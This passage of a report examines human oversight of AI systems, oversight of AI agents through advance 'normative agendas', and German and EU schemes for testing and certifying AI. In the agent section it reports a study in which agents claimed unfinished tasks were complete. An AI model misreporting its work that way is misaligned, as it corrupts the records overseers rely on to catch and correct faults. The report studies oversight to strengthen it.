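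Software can help once someone has chosen a definition. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), Baum, Sterz and others describe a monitor that highlights potentially unfair outputs. They expect it to make overseers more attentive and better at judging when to trust the system, but they base this on psychological theory. A monitor built for one kind of unfairness may also miss others.

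### Layers, gates and switches

In the certificate example, a recruiter who reads one application at a time would never see the difference in invitation rates. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore divide oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a recruiter corrects a single ranking. In systemic oversight, a developer studies the results of many decisions and may retrain the tool. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Baum is one of the paper's many co-authors.

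People in every layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring can fail because the relevant information is unavailable, or because the overseer doesn't notice it or misreads it. Distinguishing these causes helps an auditor work out why ten faults were missed, since a better screen can reveal missing information but may not help a tired recruiter.

Gaube and her co-authors turned the framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the problem to the other, which shows that the template can uncover flaws in a plan. Gaube and her colleagues did not measure whether people who use the template catch more errors, although they define effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity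 of harm.

An auditor also needs to know what happens if the overseer does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles that people often confuse. If no invitation goes out until the recruiter clicks "approve", the recruiter's involvement is constitutive, because the process cannot finish without them. This role is usually called "human in the loop". If invitations go out automatically unless the recruiter stops them, the recruiter's involvement is corrective, and the usual term is "human on the loop".

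Baum and Laux argue that oversight is always corrective. Someone who approves every ranking out of habit is part of the system rather than its overseer, and a log with a human signature under each of 1,000 decisions would not show that anyone had checked them. Providing a switch to intervene does not guarantee oversight either, because the overseer must also have the preparation and capacity to use it.

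The claim fits Article 14 imperfectly. That article covers human oversight, but its rule that two people must confirm a biometric match is a gate. Baum and Laux say they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms. They allow one person to hold both roles but consider this risky, because a recruiter who helps make decisions is poorly placed to question them. They suggest adding an independent overseer in another layer, or software that shows where the recruiter's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

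Corrective oversight can take place before a system starts, while it runs, or after it has acted. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) examines oversight after the system has acted. Baum, who is listed under CERTAIN, took part in the research. For three months, the researchers followed eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two rounds of workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

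The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students and could not see whether their feedback changed anything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), by Cedric Faas and others, had proposed ways to make such work more satisfying, and the team changed the interface accordingly. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating, and the tutors liked a feature for sharing cases with each other. But they still doubted, with some reason, that their work mattered, since their feedback was used to update the assistant only once. They had little of what Sterz and her co-authors call causal power, and changing the interface could not make up for that.

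This is evidence about motivation, which, under the four conditions, is important for self-control and fitting intentions. Eight tutors were too few for meaningful statistical tests, and Faas and colleagues did not count how many bad answers the tutors found or missed.

### Oversight of AI agents

AI agents carry out many steps on their own, which makes them harder to review, both as they act and afterwards. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles a research leader's email. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. There would be little point in having the agent if the research leader approved every message, but if she only looks at the overall pattern afterwards, some students will already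 have gone without help.

The proposed solution is to do more of the oversight in advance. The research leader writes a "normative agenda" that states what the agent should achieve, what it may not do, which values it should weigh, and when it must hand a case back to her. After each period of work, she compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda. For example, she might add that supervision requests take priority over requests from journalists. She still intervenes live, but mostly in cases that the agent must escalate under the agenda.

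For this to work, the system must be able to represent the agenda as reasons that can have exceptions, keep records that a person can realistically read, and apply revisions promptly. Baum and his co-authors match these requirements to Article 14's duties on monitoring, interpretation, overriding and stopping. They leave automation bias out of this match, which is a significant gap because someone who reads an agent's plausible justifications for hundreds of actions could easily start to accept them all. The paper does list the point at which overseers lose vigilance as an open empirical question.

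It also discusses the objection that agendas and inspection records might create only an illusion of control. A company could hold regular reviews and file the minutes without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues reply that their requirements do not prevent this but make it easier to recognise. They add that the person in charge must answer for harm within their role even if they were not at fault, so completed paperwork does not end their responsibility. This gives an injured party someone to question, but it does not show that harm becomes less likely.

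Baum and his co-authors concede that current agents do not seem to meet the requirements. They cite a study by Shapira and others in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. Such false reports would also corrupt the record that an overseer inspects. They conclude that organisations should defer high-risk uses of agents until the requirements can be met. They leave open whether going ahead would break Article 14, because the Act ties the necessary oversight to each system's risk, autonomy and context.

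## Standards and trial assessments that turn requirements into tests

An assessor cannot measure "reliability" or "transparency" directly. Somebody first has to decide what to observe, how good the result must be and which records will count as evidence. Other parts of DFKI and outside organisations have done most of this work. The main example is the voluntary quality standard that the MISSION KI initiative presented in November 2025.

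### From a value to a grade

acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, ran MISSION KI from May 2023 to December 2025 with money from the federal digital ministry. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), VDE developed the standard with the consultancy PwC Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and two testing organisations, TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. Neither DFKI nor CERTAIN is on this list.

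The standard is for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, and mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in the organisation's catalogue of AI tools, gives six quality dimensions:

- reliability, which includes performance, robustness and fallback plans;
- cybersecurity against attacks specific to AI;
- data quality, protection and governance;
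- non-discrimination, which includes accessibility and the participation of stakeholders;
- transparency, which includes documentation, explanations and communication with outsiders;
- human oversight and control.

The standard uses a method called VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables) to turn these into tests. Each dimension is a value, made up of criteria. Indicators are signs that a system meets a criterion. An observable is specific enough for an assessor to check and grade from A (best) to D (requirement not met).

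QuantPi, a company that tests AI systems, examined a customer's assistant that answers questions about the approvals a wireless device needs in each country. Lukas Bieringer of QuantPi presented the test at a CERTAIN event in Saarbrücken in October 2025, and his slides are in the same file as Ziegler-Kiefer's *Trusted AI* (2025), a talk on AI law. The test shows what the measuring step can look like, although it was not a MISSION KI assessment.

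| Step | In the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Reliability | MISSION KI |
| Criterion | Performance and robustness | MISSION KI |
| Indicator | The assistant copes with carelessly typed questions | Invented |
| Observable | Share of correct answers after a tool has added typing errors | Invented |
| Measurement | A tool alters the questions in a set of 2,475 and compares the answers with the expected ones | QuantPi's test |
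| Threshold | The grade that the criterion must reach | MISSION KI |
| Evidence | The questions, the tool's settings, the results and the reasons for the grade | MISSION KI asks for evidence; the items are invented |

Besides inserting random characters, QuantPi's tool swapped neighbouring words, changed abbreviations, and translated questions into French and back.

The threshold depends on a "protection needs analysis", in which the company works out what harm a system failure could cause. The company usually rates the need as high, moderate or low, and a high need requires an A. If a wrong answer would only waste an engineer's time, the need for reliability is low. It is much higher if the answer could lead a manufacturer to ship thousands of unapproved devices. Reliability always counts, but some other dimensions may hardly matter. For software that distributes electric power, the OECD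 gives non-discrimination a minor role and transparency a central one, because operators and regulators must be able to check the decisions.

This threshold is MISSION KI's main addition to one of its sources, VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. The VDE document describes how far a product complies with each value but leaves it to companies, users or governments to set a minimum.

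Suppose the assistant answers 90% of the original questions correctly and 84% of the altered ones. With 2,475 questions, the sampling error on the second figure is only about 1.4 percentage points, but that precision doesn't settle whether 84% deserves an A. MISSION KI ties its grades to expectations such as completed analyses, measures taken and, where relevant, explicit acceptance of the remaining risk. A grade therefore depends partly on what the company has done about the errors, and two assistants with the same error rate could receive different grades. Bieringer says the problems QuantPi meets with its customers include justifying thresholds and showing that a technical metric captures the legal requirement behind it.

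### What a pass is worth

To pass, a system must reach the required grade on every criterion, though elsewhere in the same entry OECD applies the rule to whole dimensions instead. A system that earns an A for people's ability to act and a C for supervision fails if each criterion is tested strictly, but it might pass if the two grades are averaged under "human oversight and control". A good grade for oversight needs especially careful reading, because paperwork is weak evidence of how many faults an overseer catches.

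The OECD calls the overall result a "plausibility check". A pass means the documented measures seem appropriate for the identified needs, but the standard does not quantify the remaining risk. The result covers only the version assessed and lapses if the system's purpose changes, outside conditions shift materially or developers modify the system significantly. If an assistant runs on another company's language model, an update to that model could be enough to make the result lapse.

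A company can also do the whole assessment itself, since outside validation is optional. It describes the use, rates its own protection needs, collects the evidence and awards the grades. If it understates the possible harm, it sets itself an easier target. The initiative's original plan was more ambitious. In *Mission KI* (2023), the academy acatech announced quality standards as the basis for a voluntary German AI quality seal.

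The partners launched the standard together with an open-source testing portal, which guides companies through the procedure step by step, stores their documentation and gives them access to technical testing tools. VDE also sells support. In *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), it offers to prepare the protection needs analysis and document the results together with the customer. This probably produces a better assessment than a small company could manage alone, but a report that the customer helps to write is not an independent certificate. VDE suggests that companies use their results in public tenders, so a buyer should ask who awarded the grades.

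The OECD's catalogue lists no use cases for the standard, but it relies on users to submit them, so the standard may still have been applied. The catalogue therefore has no public record of how often systems fail, or of whether two assessors would give the same system the same grades. Without knowing whether assessors would agree, it is hard to compare different companies' results, which is one of the uses VDE intends for the standard.

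### DFKI's platforms and the five medical applications

DFKI's contribution to MISSION KI focuses on high-risk systems, which the finished standard does not cover. DFKI describes two software platforms. The quality platform recommends technologies that developers can use to make a system more trustworthy while they build it. The test platform uses technical tools to measure aspects of trustworthiness. For a skin cancer detector, the quality platform might recommend a way to show which part of an image influenced the diagnosis, and the test platform might measure how accuracy changes when the images are blurred.

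The project behind this work is called TrustifAI. On its project page, DFKI's *Mission KI Innovation- and Quality Center (IQZ) Kaiserslautern*, DFKI names five applications on which its researchers are trying out the methods:

- detecting skin cancer in dermatoscopic images, which are magnified pictures of the skin;
- using medical video to identify risks before a patient is intubated for an operation;
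- supporting decisions about tumour treatment;
- forecasting demand for ambulances;
- training therapists in outpatient psychotherapy clinics.

These applications are a demanding set of trials because they differ so much. Doctors can check a skin cancer diagnosis against a tissue sample, and an ambulance service can compare a forecast with the calls that came in. But nobody can observe how a tumour patient would have fared under a different treatment, and good therapy training is even harder to define. A test platform that works for diagnosis and forecasting may therefore have little to measure in the other two.

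DFKI's descriptions of the project report no results for any of the five, such as error rates, faults that the platforms uncovered or changes that developers made in response. A convincing trial would count the faults that the test platform found but the developers' own tests missed, then check on data from another hospital whether correcting them made the system more accurate. Until DFKI publishes something like this, readers can't judge from the medical applications whether the platforms work, only where DFKI intends to use them.

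TrustifAI is easy to confuse with TRUSTIFAI, an Austrian company with no stated connection to the DFKI project. The press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026) describes the company as a joint venture of TÜV Austria, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and Johannes Kepler University Linz. Its scheme, TRUSTED AI, covers performance, robustness, secure software development and data protection for a defined use, and TÜV Austria issues the certificates. The company says it has applied the method in numerous projects but gives no figures. It also offers clients a gap analysis to find what they still lack for certification. Since TÜV Austria issues the certificates and part-owns the company that prepares clients for them, a buyer would want to know how it keeps the two roles separate.

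### Requirements for the testing tools

Every measurement in such an assessment comes from a tool that can be wrong. In QuantPi's example, somebody asks which approval a WiFi device needs in Bulgaria. The correct answer is that approval is mandatory for most devices but voluntary for those installed in a vehicle. One of QuantPi's metrics was the F1-score, which in question answering usually measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one, regardless of their order. An assistant that swapped "mandatory" and "voluntary" would score a perfect 1.0 because it used the same words, although its advice would be wrong. QuantPi also used the exact match score, which would count this answer as wrong, but would also count a correct answer as wrong if it were worded differently. Someone who saw only one of the two scores could therefore badly misjudge the assistant.

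A checker that overlooks faults also weakens the statistics. If it finds no inadmissible output among 1,000, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.3%, provided it misses nothing. If it recognises only half of the inadmissible outputs, the limit doubles to about 0.6%, and if it recognises one in ten, the limit is about 3%. The test report looks the same in all three cases, and the tester can tell them apart only by first running the checker on outputs with known faults. Deep statistical model checking has a similar weakness if its stopping rule is poor.

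In February 2026, the German standards institute DIN published Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues' *DIN SPEC 92006:2026-02 Künstliche Intelligenz*, which covers tools for testing AI. It responds to a gap identified in Germany's AI standardisation roadmap of December 2022, which was that nobody had set criteria for these tools. A DIN SPEC is quicker to produce than a full German standard because it does not need the same broad consensus. DFKI lists the document among its publications, but none of the 25 named authors appears on CERTAIN's team page.

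Before publication, Bieringer said the document would contain requirements and recommendations on matters such as correctness, documentation, traceability, reliability, reproducibility and objectivity. For the tool that adds typing errors, reproducibility would mean that a second tester can repeat the test and get the same result. Since the errors are random, the tool would have to record which ones it made. Traceability would let an auditor follow a figure in the final report back to the questions and answers behind it.

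Kaharova and colleagues want testing tools to provide proof that AI systems meet standards and regulations. The tools must meet requirements of their own for this, but a tool can be correct, reproducible and well documented and still measure the wrong thing. The F1-score in the Bulgarian example is computed correctly, but treating it as a measure of good advice would be a mistake, and only someone who knows how people use the assistant could notice it.

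### Z-Inspection, CertLab and CRAI

CERTAIN is affiliated with the Z-Inspection initiative, whose assessment process covers questions that can't be answered with a test score. According to CERTAIN, assessors develop "socio-technical scenarios", which describe how people, an organisation and an AI system might affect each other. They use these scenarios to identify ethical issues and tensions at any stage from design to use.

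As an invented example, software that forecasts ambulance demand might send more vehicles to the city, where demand is easier to predict. This would shorten the average waiting time but make people in distant villages wait longer. A test platform could report a low forecasting error without revealing the problem. In a Z-Inspection, paramedics, computer scientists and residents could discuss the scenario and recommend, for instance, a maximum waiting time for every village. Engineers could then turn this into a specification and test it. Z-Inspection is therefore most useful before anyone chooses the metrics. However, another group might identify different tensions, and a discussion does not produce a failure rate.

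Two other DFKI activities are closer to certification and to business. DFKI's *CertLab* describes a Laboratory for Certification and Digital Sovereignty, where DFKI wants to concentrate its assessment of AI systems. The laboratory can draw on DFKI's almost 20 years of evaluating the security of IT products for critical infrastructure. For AI, though, the description mostly covers plans. The laboratory "will actively promote" certification criteria and aims to become a centre of excellence, but DFKI does not mention any AI system it has assessed there. The experience with IT security may also transfer only partly, since a learned system often has no complete specification to check it against.

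CRAI is a regulatory sandbox, a setting in which medium-sized companies can develop and try out AI with researchers and regulators. The companies learn early what the EU's AI Act and Data Act require, and the regulators see how the rules work in practice. The partners build prototypes and evaluate them for transparency, explainability and fairness. According to DFKI, CRAI will also offer companies a platform with training materials, evaluation tools and "certified AI models". DFKI does not say who would certify these models or against which requirements.

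### Who tests and who certifies

Slusallek assigns practical testing to the quality centre in Kaiserslautern and basic research to CERTAIN. But DFKI's project page describes the centre only as a contact point that offers lectures, workshops and consulting. The testing tools come from the wider TrustifAI project. A company that wants its product tested may therefore find it easier to get advice from the centre than a test.

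CERTAIN's own role is less clear than this division suggests. Slusallek also says CERTAIN focuses on "developing certification", and the centre's goals include setting certification requirements and defining trust labels. But on the page listing these goals, CERTAIN names no certificate it has issued and no certification scheme of its own. The only assessment process it presents there is Z-Inspection, with which it is affiliated. CERTAIN is not independent enough to certify systems it helps to build, but it could write a scheme for others to apply, as the MISSION KI partners did for systems below the high-risk threshold.

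### The AI Act's timetable and the missing standards

The European Union has also had difficulty turning requirements into tests. The AI Act states in general terms what high-risk systems must achieve and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, the Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, when most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply, and the timeline projected delivery for the second half of that year.

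Lawmakers then postponed the requirements because late standards and late national arrangements for assessing conformity had made compliance more burdensome than expected, as the European Parliament and Council explain in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hiring tool would fall under the first date and many medical devices under the second.

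The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, appeared in the same month. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces the standard, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. It deals with how a company governs, documents and controls its AI development. An auditor can use it to check whether a company has a procedure for testing its skin cancer detector, but as a management standard it does not set how many cancers the detector may miss. The remaining planned standards cover matters such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

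A published standard gains its full legal effect only once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, has the reference published. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC already calls EN 18286 harmonised, but its announcement does not mention a citation in the Official Journal.

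### The TÜV certificates

Germany's TÜV companies are developing a joint, voluntary AI certification programme before the full set of standards is available. Their association, TÜV-Verband, announced the programme on 7 September 2026 in *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* and expected to offer it from the end of the year. On 26 November, it reported in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* that the pilot phase was finished and that regular operation would start in 2027. The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege ("care copilot").

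TÜV AI.Lab, one of the organisations behind the MISSION KI standard, developed TÜV's AI certification programme. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes three certificates that companies can choose separately. AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems that are not high-risk. For AI Risk Coverage, inspectors use documents and site visits to check how a provider limits the risks of a particular use. AI Assurance adds technical tests of selected properties, such as how well the system withstands unexpected inputs.

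These certificates would come from an outside body, unlike a MISSION KI self-assessment. An AI Risk Coverage certificate for the wireless approvals assistant could confirm that its provider has a sensible plan for wrong answers. A customer who wants to know whether the assistant copes with typing errors would need an AI Assurance certificate instead, and would have to check that robustness was among the properties tested. Hesse reports that lessons from the pilots are to go into the final test criteria, so the thresholds may still change.
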